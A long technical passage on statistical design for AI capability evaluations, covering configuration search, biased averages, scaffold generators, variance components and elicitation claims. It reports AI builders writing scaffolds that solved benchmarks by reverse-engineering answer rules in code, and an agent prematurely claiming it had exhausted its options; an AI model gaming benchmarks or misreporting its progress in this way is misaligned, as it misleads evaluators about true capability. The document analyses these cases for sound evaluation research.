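Strand and colleagues also searched for cheap and accurate pipelines on healthcare documents. The agent's most accurate pipelines had a median accuracy of 77%, compared with 71.5% for the best version of TPE, and cost 58% as much per query. These accuracies are less reliable than the ones in the table because they were measured on the same 100 questions that guided the search.

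Language models are not always better optimisers than classical methods. Brunzema and colleagues cite a study in which TPE and another classical method tuned a language model better than language models working alone. Their own system, in which an agent can consult a surrogate model and overrule it, matched standard Bayesian optimisation when it had no prior knowledge and did better when given hints in plain language. This fits the explanation that language models help mainly by bringing in prior knowledge. An evaluator with a new scaffold may have little such knowledge to provide.

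### Where random search did as well

In Strand and colleagues' table, TPE leads random search by 1.0, 3.1 and 1.8 points. Judging by the spread between seeds, the standard errors are about 2.3, 1.5 and 1.8 points, so only the 3.1-point lead, on MuSiQue, is much more than noise.

Orbach and colleagues found TPE and random search roughly equal. Unusually, they had tested all 162 configurations in their space on five datasets, so they could compare each search with the full grid. Testing about 10 configurations was enough to find one that scored as well on separate test questions as the one the full grid would have chosen.

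Two details explain much of this. TPE chose its first five configurations at random, so it made only five guided choices in a search of ten, too few to test the method well. The answering model also mattered more than any other setting, and each of the three models appeared in a third of the configurations, so ten random draws had a 98% chance of including the best model. The quickest method was a sweep that chose the answering model first and kept each improvement. Sweeps that started with the retrieval settings took longer.

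A search that "matches" the grid may still score slightly lower. On the medical questions, fewer than 5% of configurations scored in the top fifth of the range, so ten random draws would include one of them only about 40% of the time. But the whole range was 13 points and the top fifth spanned less than 3, so a search could miss all of those top configurations and still score only slightly below the best. *AutoRAG-HP* (2024) reports similarly flat regions, where many combinations of settings score almost the same.

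Chen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 13 search methods on seven datasets. Each search tested 30 of more than 30,000 possible configurations and ran with three seeds. Six methods, including random search, led on at least one dataset. Tuning one setting at a time had the best average rank, 4.6, although it didn't lead on any dataset. Random search had the fourth-best average rank, 5.6, just behind TPE at 5.1.

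In a further test by Chen and colleagues, on HotpotQA with 20 configurations per search, 11 of the 12 other methods beat random search. Only 7 of the 12 did in the main comparison, which used the same dataset but 30 configurations. Guided methods should benefit from more configurations, so the most likely reason for the drop is that three seeds are too few to rank methods this close together.

Any search looks efficient when compared with a full grid. Afzal, Zheng and Matthes (2026) report in *Beyond Grid Search* that Bayesian optimisation reached accuracy comparable to a grid's in up to 84% less time. But random search, which ignores earlier results, got a similar result to the grid on Orbach and colleagues' data while testing 94% fewer configurations. Comparing a search with random draws on the same budget is more useful.

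An evaluator who can test only 10 or 20 configurations should therefore draw them at random, or first choose a setting for the factor she expects to matter most and then tune the rest. A surrogate is more likely to be worth using when she can test 50 or more, good configurations are rare, and scores are precise enough to identify them. Most of these experiments tuned small models on question answering, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to agents on long tasks.

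### Why a search gives biased averages

An adaptive search tests good configurations more often, so the plain average of its scores overestimates the average score across the declared space. This bias also affects comparisons between factors.

Suppose scaffolds B and C are equally good, and a configuration scores 50% with a large budget and 30% with a small one. The evaluator first tests 10 configurations for each combination of scaffold and budget. By chance, the best early score belongs to C with a large budget, and the search tests 40 more configurations of that kind. Scaffold C now averages

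(10 × 30 + 50 × 50)/60 = 46.7%,

while B averages 40%. Scaffold C appears to add nearly 7 points, all of which come from the larger budget. A regression that includes the budget would correct this, provided its formula is right.

Regression can't fully correct the bias that comes from stopping early, which successive halving introduces in every round. For example, an evaluator might compare two configurations that each truly solve half of all tasks. She tests each on 10 tasks, drops the one with the lower score, and tests the other on 10 more. On average, the dropped configuration scores about 41%, because she stopped testing it after an unlucky result. The kept one averages about 59% on its first 10 tasks and about 54% over all 20. The two appear about 13 points apart even though they are equally good, and the average of their scores, about 48%, is below the true 50%.

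The evaluator can fix this by reserving some of her 6,000 trials for a random sample of configurations. For example, she could use 1,200 trials to test 60 configurations, drawn using the sampling rule declared for the space, on 20 randomly chosen tasks each. She then estimates averages and main effects from those results alone. She can still use the same scores to start the search, since she chose the configurations before seeing any results. But her estimates must include every reserved configuration, even those that do badly, and exclude any extra trials the search later runs on those that do well.

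If scores have a standard deviation of 8 points between configurations, the reserve would estimate the average score with a standard error of about 1.8 points. The difference between two scaffolds, with 20 configurations each, would have a standard error of about 4.3 points. The reserve is therefore good enough for estimating the average, but can detect only large main effects.

Weighting is an alternative when the search chooses at random with known probabilities, as some bandits do. A configuration that had a 10% chance of selection counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be chosen. This corrects the average but makes it noisy. It fails for expected improvement, which always picks the configuration with the highest value, so the others have no chance of selection.

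## Prompts and scaffolds that cannot be listed in full

The evaluator in the running example has treated her four prompt templates as levels of a factor. If none of them suits the model, she can't discover this with any of the designs described so far, because they only combine levels she has already listed. The same is true of her three scaffolds.

### Coverage relative to a generator

The usual measures of coverage need either a complete list of levels or a distance between configurations. No usable list of possible prompts exists. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, nobody can count the rest.

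Text also has no natural measure of distance. "Check your answer" and "Don't check your answer" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while two paraphrases with the same effect may share hardly any words. An embedding model can place texts with similar meanings close together, but scores sometimes depend on details that carry almost no meaning, such as the punctuation between answer options. Distance is even harder to define for code. *Meta-Harness* (2026), which describes a system that searches over scaffold code, points out that a small change to how a scaffold retrieves or stores information can alter behaviour many steps later. Two nearly identical programs may therefore score very differently.

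Third, there is no neutral way to sample prompts. The evaluator can draw a temperature uniformly between 0 and 1, but drawing tokens uniformly produces gibberish. A sensible sample has to come from a process that somebody chose, called the *generator*. The evaluator might ask colleagues for prompts, collect them from public code, or have a model write paraphrases. Each generator produces some kinds of prompt often and others never.

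Any coverage figure for text measures coverage only of what a particular generator produces. If the evaluator asks a model for 200 paraphrases of her first template and tests all of them, she has covered that set but learned nothing about prompts that include worked examples. Similarly, 59 independent draws will still probably include one from the top 5%, but only the top 5% of what the generator produces.

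### Sampling along named dimensions

One way to make prompts searchable is to split them into parts and list some options for each part. Habba, Arviv and colleagues, in *DOVE* (2025), did this for multiple-choice questions. They used 13 phrasings of the instruction, 7 separators between the answer options, 6 ways of labelling the options, 6 ways of ordering them, and either no worked examples or five. Each question therefore has

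13 × 7 × 6 × 6 × 2 = 6,552 variants.

They took 100 questions from each of 78 data sets and ran the variants on small open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. This produced about 250 million answers, which would cost over $25,000 to generate on rented computers.

In the most extreme result, OLMo scored anywhere from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, depending on the prompt. Random guessing would score much higher than 1%, so the low score must have a systematic cause. One of the six answer orderings always puts the correct answer first. A model that almost always picks the first option would score near 100% with that ordering and near zero when the correct answer is always somewhere else. If that is the cause, the range mostly measures the model's preference for a position, and nobody could use the best ordering without already knowing the answers.

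Habba and colleagues also used the data to simulate choosing a prompt on a limited budget. Picking the best option for each dimension separately, by averaging over the others, worked better than picking the complete prompt with the highest observed score, a method that became reliable only after tens of millions of answers. This is expected, because there are 3,276 prompts without worked examples, so a sample of 100,000 answers has about 30 for each prompt but about 7,700 for each phrasing. Choosing each option separately works well only if interactions are modest, which is plausible for separators and labels but less so for scaffolds and tools.

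Habba and colleagues propose calling a question "inherently hard" for a model if the model fails it under every variant, and suggest that such questions mark the real limits of the model's capabilities. Their data don't support this, because none of their five dimensions covers tools or step-by-step reasoning, and step-by-step reasoning accounted for most of the gain in Aali and colleagues' experiment. Failure under all 6,552 variants shows only that a question is hard for the model within this family of prompts. Habba and colleagues acknowledge that their dimensions are only a selection.

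### Turning prompts into features

A Gaussian process needs numbers, and a prompt can supply them if something rates it on a few scales. Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding by Elicitation*, have a language model choose the scales and do the rating. Their method, ReElicit, works like this:

1. Score five initial prompts on the benchmark.
2. Show a language model the prompts and their scores, and ask it for a few features that might explain the differences, such as how strictly a prompt controls the answer format.
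3. Have the model rate every prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature, without seeing the scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, and keep the set of features that best predicts the scores of prompts left out of the fit.
5. Fit a Gaussian process to the ratings and use an acquisition function to choose five promising combinations of feature values.
6. Ask the model to write a prompt for each combination, rate the result, and revise it until its ratings are close to the target.
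7. Score the five new prompts and return to step 2.

In this method, the surrogate determines where to search and the language model translates between text and numbers, whereas in Strand and colleagues' search the model proposed the next configuration itself. This method receives only one overall score per prompt and no information about which questions failed.

Lin and colleagues tested this on ten tasks involving mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, most of which had 250 or 500 questions. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the prompts and Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions. They ran each search with 30 random seeds and tested 30 prompts per run. The four baselines had the same budget and the same five initial prompts. The averages below are calculated from the reported scores on the ten tasks.

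| Method | How it proposes prompts | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| ReElicit | Features and a surrogate | 58.8% |
| APE | New prompts, ignoring earlier results | 57.3% |
| OPRO | A model sees earlier prompts and their scores | 56.8% |
| TextGrad | A model criticises earlier prompts, then revises them | 55.1% |
| PromptBreeder | A model mutates and combines good prompts | 54.0% |

ReElicit was the best method, or statistically tied with the best, on all ten tasks, and it beat APE in 70% of the paired searches. But its average lead over APE was only 1.5 points, and a third of that came from one task, evaluating Boolean expressions. APE does not use earlier results from the search, so it is the closest equivalent to random search here, and it came second. As in the experiments on retrieval pipelines, independent draws from a good generator are hard to beat by much.

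The scores for all five methods are probably too high, because each is the best score among 30 prompts on the same questions that guided the search. ReElicit also makes many extra calls to the larger model, which fall outside the budget of 30 tests. When testing a prompt is cheap, an evaluator could instead spend that money on testing more of APE's prompts.

It is tempting to measure coverage in the feature space, where distances do exist. Lin and colleagues prove a result that shows what this would require. Suppose there is an ideal set of features under which scores change smoothly, and every prompt's ratings lie within a distance η of its ideal ones. A prompt that is within δ of the best according to the model's features is then within

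δ + 2BLη

of the true best, where B and L measure how sharply scores can change. If BL = 1 and η = 0.1, the second term alone is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Nobody can measure η, because the ideal features are unknown. If no feature describes worked examples, a prompt with them may get the same ratings as one without, and the feature space will look full even if the evaluator has tested only one of the two.

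### Letting a model write prompts and settings

A broader approach is to have a language model revise the text directly while a program selects which versions to keep. *Evolving Excellence* (Brookes, Voskanyan et al., 2025) describes Artemis, a commercial platform from TurinTech AI, where most of the paper's authors work. Artemis searches jointly over prompts, tool descriptions, model choices and numerical settings.

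Artemis first identifies the parts of an agent's code that can be changed. Language models then rewrite individual parts and merge pieces of successful versions. Quick checks, such as a score from a language model, remove unpromising candidates, and Artemis runs the rest on the benchmark. The best candidates become the starting point for the next generation. When the parts interact, Artemis can use Bayesian optimisation to choose a combination of versions. Brookes and colleagues tested Artemis on four agents.

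| Agent and task | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE Agent, 40 programming contest problems | 66.0% accepted | 75.0% accepted | 0.10 |
| Mini-SWE Agent, speeding up 140 Python functions | Score of 0.891 | Score of 0.981 | Below 0.005 |
| CrewAI Agent, mathematics, tokens per problem | 12,033 | 7,330 | Below 0.000001 |
| CrewAI Agent, mathematics, accuracy | 82% | 76% | 0.027 |
| MathTales-Teacher, 300 school mathematics problems | 59% | 81% | Below 0.001 |

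The main reported gain for the ALE Agent took 411 hours of search and could be due to chance. The CrewAI Agent became cheaper partly because new token limits made it give up on the most expensive problems. MathTales-Teacher's 22-point gain is well supported, but the search ran for only two generations of three candidates each. A search that small can add so much only when the starting prompts are poor, and the original agent often got stuck in a loop and finished only 80% of its problems.

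All these comparisons are with the starting configuration. None includes the same number of prompts written independently by a language model, so the results don't establish that the evolutionary part of the search helps. TurinTech also keeps the full platform private, so outsiders cannot draw more candidates from the same generator.

### Letting a model write the whole scaffold

*Meta-Harness* gives a coding agent the code, scores and logs of every scaffold tried so far. The agent chooses which of these to read, diagnoses what went wrong, and decides whether to make a small edit or start again. *WHALE* (2026) uses the same search. It scores each new scaffold with one attempt per task, adds it to an archive, and selects the highest-scoring scaffold in the archive, so a scaffold can win because of a single lucky run. *SoL-Pi* (2026), another scaffold search, cites work that found that such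 methods bring limited gains on held-out tasks.

Some systems narrow the space of scaffolds before searching it. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), the agent can edit only a stated set of components, and it receives summaries of earlier proposals so that it doesn't repeat failed fixes. A narrower space is easier to search and describe, but it may exclude a good scaffold.

The most informative experiment on scaffold writing is by Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*. They asked strong "builder" models to write scaffolds for a weaker "target" model, usually GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks came from four benchmarks about what characters in a story believe or want. Each builder received the rules, an example of how to call the target, and 195 questions with answers. It wrote a scaffold, ran it on those questions, studied the errors, revised it, and submitted a final version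 when it was satisfied. Qian and colleagues then ran that version on 3,900 questions. (Since 195 is exactly 5% of 3,900, the larger set may include the smaller one, but this would hardly change the scores.)

| Set-up for GPT-5.4-mini | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No scaffold | 48.8% |
| Average of 57 scaffolds written by models | 76.3% |
| Best scaffold written by a model (GPT-5.5) | 91.2% |
| Scaffold designed by people for such tasks | 93.9% |

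All 57 scaffolds beat the target's unaided score. On average, the builders tested their work only about five times, and their best score on the 195 questions was 2 points higher than the final score, so overfitting was mild.

In the run that scored 91.2%, ordinary code answered 86% of the questions without consulting GPT-5.4-mini. In another run, by Claude Opus 4.7, code answered every question and the score was 87.9%. The builders had worked out the rules by which the benchmarks generate their answers and turned them into programs. Such a result is useful to someone who wants a cheap system for these questions, but it is weak evidence of what GPT-5.4-mini can do. An evaluator who lets a strong model write scaffolds for a weaker one needs to check whether the weaker model or the strong model's code is solving the tasks.

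### Best score against search effort

Even without a complete list, the evaluator can measure how quickly the best score rises as she tries more prompts or scaffolds. Suppose a generator has produced 60 scaffolds independently. She can draw many random subsets of 10, 20 and 40 scaffolds, find the best score in each subset, and average these best scores for each subset size. If the averages are 48%, 52% and 56%, each doubling has added 4 points, and she has little reason to assume that the next doubling will add nothing.

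Noise alone can make the best observed score rise as more scaffolds are tried. If all 60 scaffolds truly solve 50% of tasks and each score has an independent standard error of 5 points, the best observed score will average about 62%. To avoid this bias, the researcher should choose the best scaffold in each subset using one set of tasks and plot its score on another.

A flat curve is harder to interpret than a rising one, because the searcher may have stopped making good proposals. In a June 2026 experiment, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a prompt so that poems by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, would please a hidden judge. It could learn the judge's preferences only from a limited budget of scored poems. As the budget grew, Opus left a larger share unused. In some runs with a budget of 10,000, the scaffold answered every submission with an instruction to work harder. In 13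 of 15 such runs, Opus reported that it had reached a plateau or exhausted its options. These runs had more than half of their budget left on average.

The researchers roughly doubled the final score at every budget by telling the agent that a nearly perfect prompt existed, giving it general advice on searching, and replacing it whenever it submitted with a fresh copy that received a summary and the earlier files. The experiment covers only one kind of task, and an evaluator usually can't truthfully promise that a nearly perfect prompt exists. Still, the experiment shows that an agent saying it has run out of ideas is poor evidence that no better prompt exists. When a language model runs the search, its own prompt and scaffold also affect the result.

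How effort is measured also matters. Across the runs by Qian and colleagues, the number of tests on the 195 questions was almost unrelated to the final score (a correlation of 0.17). This doesn't show that testing is useless, because builders decided when to stop, and those in difficulty may have tested more. Raising the reasoning effort of one builder, Opus 4.7, made a clearer difference. Its average score rose from 71.1% at low effort to 79.3%, 80.7% and 85.6% at the three higher levels. Plotting scores against the number of tests would not have shown this effect.

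### Agreement between independent searches

Another check is to run the whole search several times from the beginning. If the results differ widely, one search was not enough. Qian and colleagues ran each combination of builder, coding platform and target three times. The standard deviation between repeats averaged 3.6 points, but in the worst case the highest and lowest of the three were 20 points apart. The largest gaps came from scaffolds that answered with code, where one mistake in a rule could make hundreds of answers wrong.

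Close agreement between repeated searches is much weaker evidence of a performance limit than it looks. Opus 4.7 at low effort, working in Claude Code, produced three scaffolds that averaged 69.4% with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, but at its highest effort on the same platform it averaged 87.2%. Repeats of one search miss the same options, so an evaluator who wants to know whether something better exists should vary the generator, for example by using different builder models or human teams.

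She can also compare which tasks the searches solve. The top scaffolds in this experiment each repaired about 83% of the target's original errors, and 97% of the errors were repaired by at least one of them. This suggests that combining scaffolds could help, though less than the 97% figure implies. Many questions had only two possible answers, so some scaffolds would have been right by luck, and nobody can choose the right scaffold for each question without knowing the answer.

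### Estimating the chance of a new type

Ecologists face a similar problem when they sample animals without a full list of species. The *Good-Turing estimator* uses the species seen only once to estimate the probability that the next animal belongs to a species not yet seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses the estimator for a different purpose, defines it as the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once.

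Suppose the evaluator generates 60 scaffolds and sorts them into types, such as "one agent in a loop", "a planner and a reviewer" or "several attempts and a vote". Twelve of the scaffolds belong to types that appear only once. The estimated chance that the next scaffold will be a new type is

12/60 = 20%.

This works because it is equivalent to setting aside each scaffold in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 59. For 12 of the 60 it does not, so a scaffold added to 59 others has been of a new type 20% of the time. The estimate is rough. If another five types appeared exactly twice, a standard formula gives a standard error of about 7 points, so the true chance could plausibly be from 5% to 35%.

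The calculation assumes independent draws from one fixed generator. An adaptive search breaks this assumption because after one good result it may produce twenty variations on the same design. New types then become rare because the search no longer explores other designs. *STADS* (2018), which applies these methods to automatic software testing, includes the size of this bias among its research questions. The simplest solution is to apply the estimator to scaffolds written independently, before any of them has been scored. Even then, changing the model that writes them, or its instructions, changes the generator and requires a new estimate.

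The estimate also depends on how the programs are sorted into types. If every distinct program counts as its own type, all 60 appear once and the estimate is 100%. If there are only two types, with code and without, it is probably zero. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, the rarest of 12 techniques appeared in 3 of the 57 scaffolds, so none appeared exactly once and the estimated chance of a new technique would be zero. But the researchers drew up the list of techniques after looking at the scaffolds. Sorting the same scaffolds by their combinations of techniques could also give a much higher estimate.

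The evaluator should therefore write the sorting rule before she sees the scaffolds and have two people apply it separately. For example, *RobustSGPO* (2026), a scaffold search, groups versions by which part of the scaffold an edit changes and whether the edit adds, removes or alters something. A rule like this is easy to apply, but it may not separate good scaffolds from bad ones. A 20% chance of finding a new type can't be used to predict how well that type will score.

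### Can a search show what a system cannot do?

A common argument is that a finite search can never show that a system lacks a capability, because an untested prompt might still elicit it. One success does show that the capability exists, so on this view the best score from any search is only a lower bound on what the system can do.

A success shows what a model can do only if it came from that model and, where it could be luck, happened more than once. The 91.2% for GPT-5.4-mini measures what GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini can do together, since GPT-5.5 did most of the work in advance.

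Failing to find a prompt that works does not by itself show that none exists, but people sometimes have other evidence. For example, a model limited to 10,000 tokens cannot write a 50,000-token answer with any prompt. People can identify limits like this from knowledge of the task, which lets them rule out all prompts at once.

Failures also support a weaker claim, an upper limit on the chance that another scaffold would succeed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that when testing has exposed no error, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. In the example, that bound is about 20%, provided a successful scaffold would count as a new type. Counting failures directly gives a tighter limit. If none of 60 independently generated scaffolds solves a task, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of scaffolds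 from this generator would solve it.

The limit applies only to a single attempt, and an attacker can keep trying. If 4% of scaffolds work, a hundred draws will include at least one success 98% of the time. The limit also applies only to people who use a similar generator.

The main reply to the argument is to limit the claim to an actor with stated skill, time and money. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* supports this approach by relating a model's measured capability to kinds of malicious actor who differ in their ability to apply elicitation techniques, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. The institute publishes a checklist for such experiments, but its protocol page gives no figures for time or money, so evaluators have to choose their own. For example, an evaluator might claim that two experienced engineers with public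 tools, two weeks and $20,000 would not get the model to solve more than 30% of the tasks.

She can test this claim, unlike one about all possible prompts, by giving several teams those resources and measuring what they achieve. If five teams all stay below 30%, a sixth comparable team could still have up to a 45% chance of reaching 30%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 teams, all staying below 30%, and few organisations can afford that many human teams. Automated searches are cheaper to repeat, and Qian and colleagues ran 72 of them, but their results apply to human attackers only if the searches are at least as good as the attackers at finding scaffolds.

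The harder problem is that the effort needed to obtain a scaffold changes. A scaffold that takes experts months to build may take almost no effort to copy once somebody publishes it. Good scaffolds can also work on other models. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that scaffolds found by the Meta-Harness search improved results on olympiad-level mathematics by an average of 4.7 points across five models that the search had not used. Improvements can be much larger. The AI Security Institute compares the gains from elicitation to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 also rose far more after two changes to the settings.

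Evaluators should therefore date any claim about an actor's limits and retest it when better scaffolds or stronger builder models appear. They can also search with more resources than the actor has, since work that takes an expert team today may take an amateur an afternoon next year. The AI Security Institute similarly proposes elicitation experiments to forecast future capabilities. Retesting helps most while the developer can still restrict access to the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model if a better scaffold makes the old claim false.

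## Dividing a budget among tasks, configurations and repeats

An evaluator who has a budget of 600 trials can use them to cover more tasks, cover more configurations, or repeat the same test. Each option averages out a different source of variation, so the best split depends on how large those sources are.

### The variance of an average score

Suppose she wants the average score over her declared space. She draws n_t tasks and n_c configurations at random, and tests every task under every configuration r times. The variation in single scores has four sources, and the amount that each contributes is its *variance component*:

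- V_task, because some tasks are harder than others
- V_config, because some configurations score higher than others
- V_task-config, because some configurations suit particular tasks
- V_repeat, because the same configuration can pass a task once and fail it the next time.

The variance of her average score is

V_task/n_t + V_config/n_c + V_task-config/(n_t n_c) + V_repeat/(n_t n_c r).

The number of repeats appears only in the last term, so repeats do nothing to reduce the other three.

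Take invented components of 0.10, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. They add up to 0.23, which is the variance of pass/fail results when about 36% of trials pass. If she has 100 tasks and repeats one configuration six times, the variance is

0.10/100 + 0.01/1 + 0.04/100 + 0.08/600 = 0.0115,

and its square root gives a standard error of 10.7 points. If she tests six configurations once each, the variance is

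0.10/100 + 0.01/6 + 0.04/600 + 0.08/600 = 0.0029,

and the standard error is 5.4 points, for the same 600 trials.

Differences between configurations make up only 4% of the variance in single trials here, but 87% of the variance of the first average, because testing 100 tasks shrinks every term except the one for configurations. A source with a small share of the variation in single scores can therefore account for most of the error in an average.

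The six configurations also have to be separate draws from the declared space. If 0.006 of the 0.01 comes from the scaffold and she tests six prompts in one scaffold, averaging over the prompts does not reduce the scaffold's part, and the standard error is 8.9 points instead of 5.4.

She can lower the standard error further, to 3.7 points, by giving up the full crossing and testing 60 configurations on 10 tasks each, with each task used six times. Adding configurations could hardly lower it more, since the 100 tasks alone contribute 3.2 points. With 600 tasks and a different configuration for each, the standard error would be 2.0 points. Using many configurations is more practical for prompts and temperatures, which take seconds to change, than for scaffolds, which can take days to set up.

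### Why comparisons need the same tasks

Spreading configurations thinly over tasks is a poor way to compare them, because a configuration that happens to get ten hard tasks will look bad. When two configurations run on the same tasks, differences in difficulty cancel, and the variance of the gap between their scores is

2 × (V_task-config + V_repeat/r)/n_t.

With 100 shared tasks and one run each, the standard error of the gap is 4.9 points. If each configuration has a separate set of 100 tasks, the formula includes V_task again and the standard error is 6.6 points. She would need about 1.8 times as many tasks per configuration to bring it back to 4.9 points.

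By the same formula, running each task six times instead of once would cut the standard error from 4.9 to 3.3 points, but using six times as many tasks would cut it to 2.0 with the same number of trials. Repeats are therefore worth running mainly when she has run out of tasks. She still needs a few, because without them she cannot tell whether a configuration really suits a particular task or did well on it by chance.

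### A fixed list or a sample

The figure of 10.7 points applies when the one tested configuration is used to represent the whole declared space. If the evaluator only wants to know about that configuration, V_config is irrelevant and the same data give a far more precise estimate. The table gives the standard error, in points, for three claims she could make from 600 trials.

| Claim | One configuration, six runs | Six configurations, one run each |
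|---|---|---|
| The tested configurations, on these 100 tasks | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The tested configurations, on tasks like these | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| The declared space, on tasks like these | 10.7 | 5.4 |

Configurations are a fixed list when the claim names them, as in "the average over Agentless, SWE-agent and OpenCode", and a sample when the evaluator drew them by a stated rule and wants to generalize to those not drawn. Three scaffolds picked for their popularity are a fixed list, and no formula can justify treating them as a sample of scaffolds in general.

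In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish performance on the exact questions in a benchmark (*benchmark accuracy*) from performance on all similar questions (*generalized accuracy*). According to NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is right for generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy.

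### Using a pilot to plan the test

The variance components in the example are invented, and in practice an evaluator has to estimate them. She can use *generalisability theory*, which psychologists developed for test scores and ratings. She first estimates the components from a small crossed experiment. Then, in a *decision study*, she puts the estimates into formulas like the one above to project the precision of designs that have not yet been run.

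Suppose her pilot tests 30 tasks under five configurations, twice each, for 300 trials. She gets V_repeat from the pairs of identical runs. With pass/fail scores it is half the share of pairs that disagree, so a disagreement rate of 16% gives 0.08. (The 13% of outcomes that flipped between reruns in Liu and Han's coding experiment would give 0.065.)

For V_config, she takes the variance of the five configuration averages, say 0.0127, and subtracts what the other sources would produce by themselves:

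0.0127 − 0.04/30 − 0.08/60 = 0.010.

People often skip the subtraction and so mistake chance variation for a difference between configurations. The same error probably inflated the interaction shares in *MedicalHarness*.

An estimate of V_config from five configurations is very rough. If their true scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for V_config runs from about 0.002 to 0.10, so typical differences between configurations could be from 4 to 32 points. Spreading the same 300 trials over 20 configurations and 15 tasks, with one run each, would narrow the interval to 0.002–0.03. A pilot meant to measure differences between configurations should include many of them, even if that means fewer repeats.

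The decision study also has to match the type of decision. In an *absolute* decision, such as whether a model scores above 80%, everything that shifts the score counts as error. A prompt adds error to a *relative* decision, such as which of two models is better, only to the extent that it shifts their scores by different amounts.

### What dominated in four language-model tests

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied this approach to safety labels, multiple-choice questions, ratings of political ideology and an audit of propaganda. The main source of measurement error differed among the four tests.

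The safety test used 36 prompts from the benchmark AILuminate. Four models answered them, which left 141 responses after three refusals. Three other models then judged each response safe or unsafe, with five wordings of the judging instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats, for 50,760 calls that cost about $12. The interaction between response and judge accounted for 43.9% of the variance, the largest share. The judges largely agreed on the overall share of safe responses (about 94%) but disagreed about which ones were unsafe. The wording of the instructions and the temperature each accounted for less than 5% of the variance.

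On 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differences in question difficulty accounted for about 43% of the variance. Another 21% came from different models answering different questions correctly, 20% from run-to-run variation, and only about 0.5% from prompt wording. Prompt wording also accounted for only 0.46% when judges rated the ideology of 150 texts on a five-point scale. When judges compared the texts in pairs, run-to-run variation (39.8%) and the interaction between item and judge (37.8%) were about equally large.

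These percentages are shares of the variance in single scores, so the prompt's small share doesn't mean evaluators can ignore prompt wording. With 200 questions and one prompt, averaging leaves the prompt's 0.5% unchanged. If the other 99.5% all shrinks in proportion to the number of questions, it falls to about 0.5% too, and the choice of prompt contributes about half the variance of the final average.

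This fits what Messing found when simulating three ways to spend the same budget on MMLU. Methods that used a single prompt stopped improving after using all 200 questions. The method guided by a decision study added questions first, then prompts, and ended with about half the error. The simulation's target was probably the average over the same questions and prompts. If so, a method that uses all the prompts is bound to get closer to it.

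Messing also projected the cost and precision of 360 designs for the safety test. The table compares two of them with the usual practice of one prompt, one judge and no repeats. All three use the same 141 responses.

| Design | Calls, relative to usual practice | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 judge, 1 run | 1× | Baseline |
| 3 prompts, 3 judges, 1 run | 9× | 49% lower |
| 5 prompts, 3 judges, 8 runs | 120× | Only 3% lower again |

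Nearly all of the gain came from adding a second and third judge and prompt, and almost none from repeats. In a test that already has several prompts and judges, doubling the number of responses would cut the variance by 38.7%, which implies that about 77% of the variance shrinks as responses are added. The other 23% would remain with any number of responses, so the standard error could not fall below about half its present value.

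However, these prompts were instructions to the judges, as were those in the ideology test. Only the MMLU test varied the wording that the tested models saw, and those models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1) are now old. None of the tests varied a scaffold or tools. The results are useful guidance on scoring with judge models but provide little evidence about how much configurations matter for agents.

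The wordings were also all paraphrases of a single instruction, written by one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Formulas for samples assume *exchangeability*, roughly that any draw could have taken the place of any other. Five paraphrases by one model may be exchangeable with each other but not with prompts that different engineers would write, so Messing treats the prompt components as lower bounds. The results also depended on the choice of judges. The interaction between response and judge rose to 60.6% of the variance with three closed frontier models as judges, and was 28.3% with three open-weight models.

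The propaganda audit is the only one of the four with human judgements to compare against. Nine people decided whether each of 50 responses favoured one country over another. Single pipelines agreed with the human majority on 76.3% of responses on average, and averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80%. This beat 73% of the single pipelines, but the gain over the average pipeline was about two responses out of 50.

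For a pilot, Messing recommends at least 30 items, three prompts and five repeats, or 450 calls. In simulations based on invented variance components, pilots usually identified the most useful improvement, but they did little better than chance when two improvements were nearly equal. Variance projections were also inaccurate when the components came from a different model. Errors exceeded 50% when components from a low-noise model were applied to a noisier one, and 100% in the reverse case. The top recommendation was still right about nine times in ten, so an evaluator can use another model's pilot to decide what to add, but should not use it to calculate a confidence interval.

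### Mixed models for pass/fail scores

The formulas so far treat effects as points that add up, which works badly near 0% and 100%. A prompt that adds 10 points at 50% cannot add 10 points at 95%. A *generalized linear mixed model* avoids this by adding effects on the scale of log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of passing:

log-odds of a pass = overall level + model effect + task effect + configuration effect + interactions.

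An effect of +1 raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 95% chance to only 98%. The model is "mixed" because it combines fixed effects, which it estimates separately for each named level, with random effects, which it treats as draws from a normal distribution. If a configuration passes a task three times out of three, the model still estimates its chance of passing at below 100%, because it pulls the estimate towards the results on other tasks. The pull is stronger when there are fewer trials.

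A mixed model also accounts for how scores are grouped. A random effect for each configuration would largely have prevented the false effects in the regression by Ackerman and colleagues.

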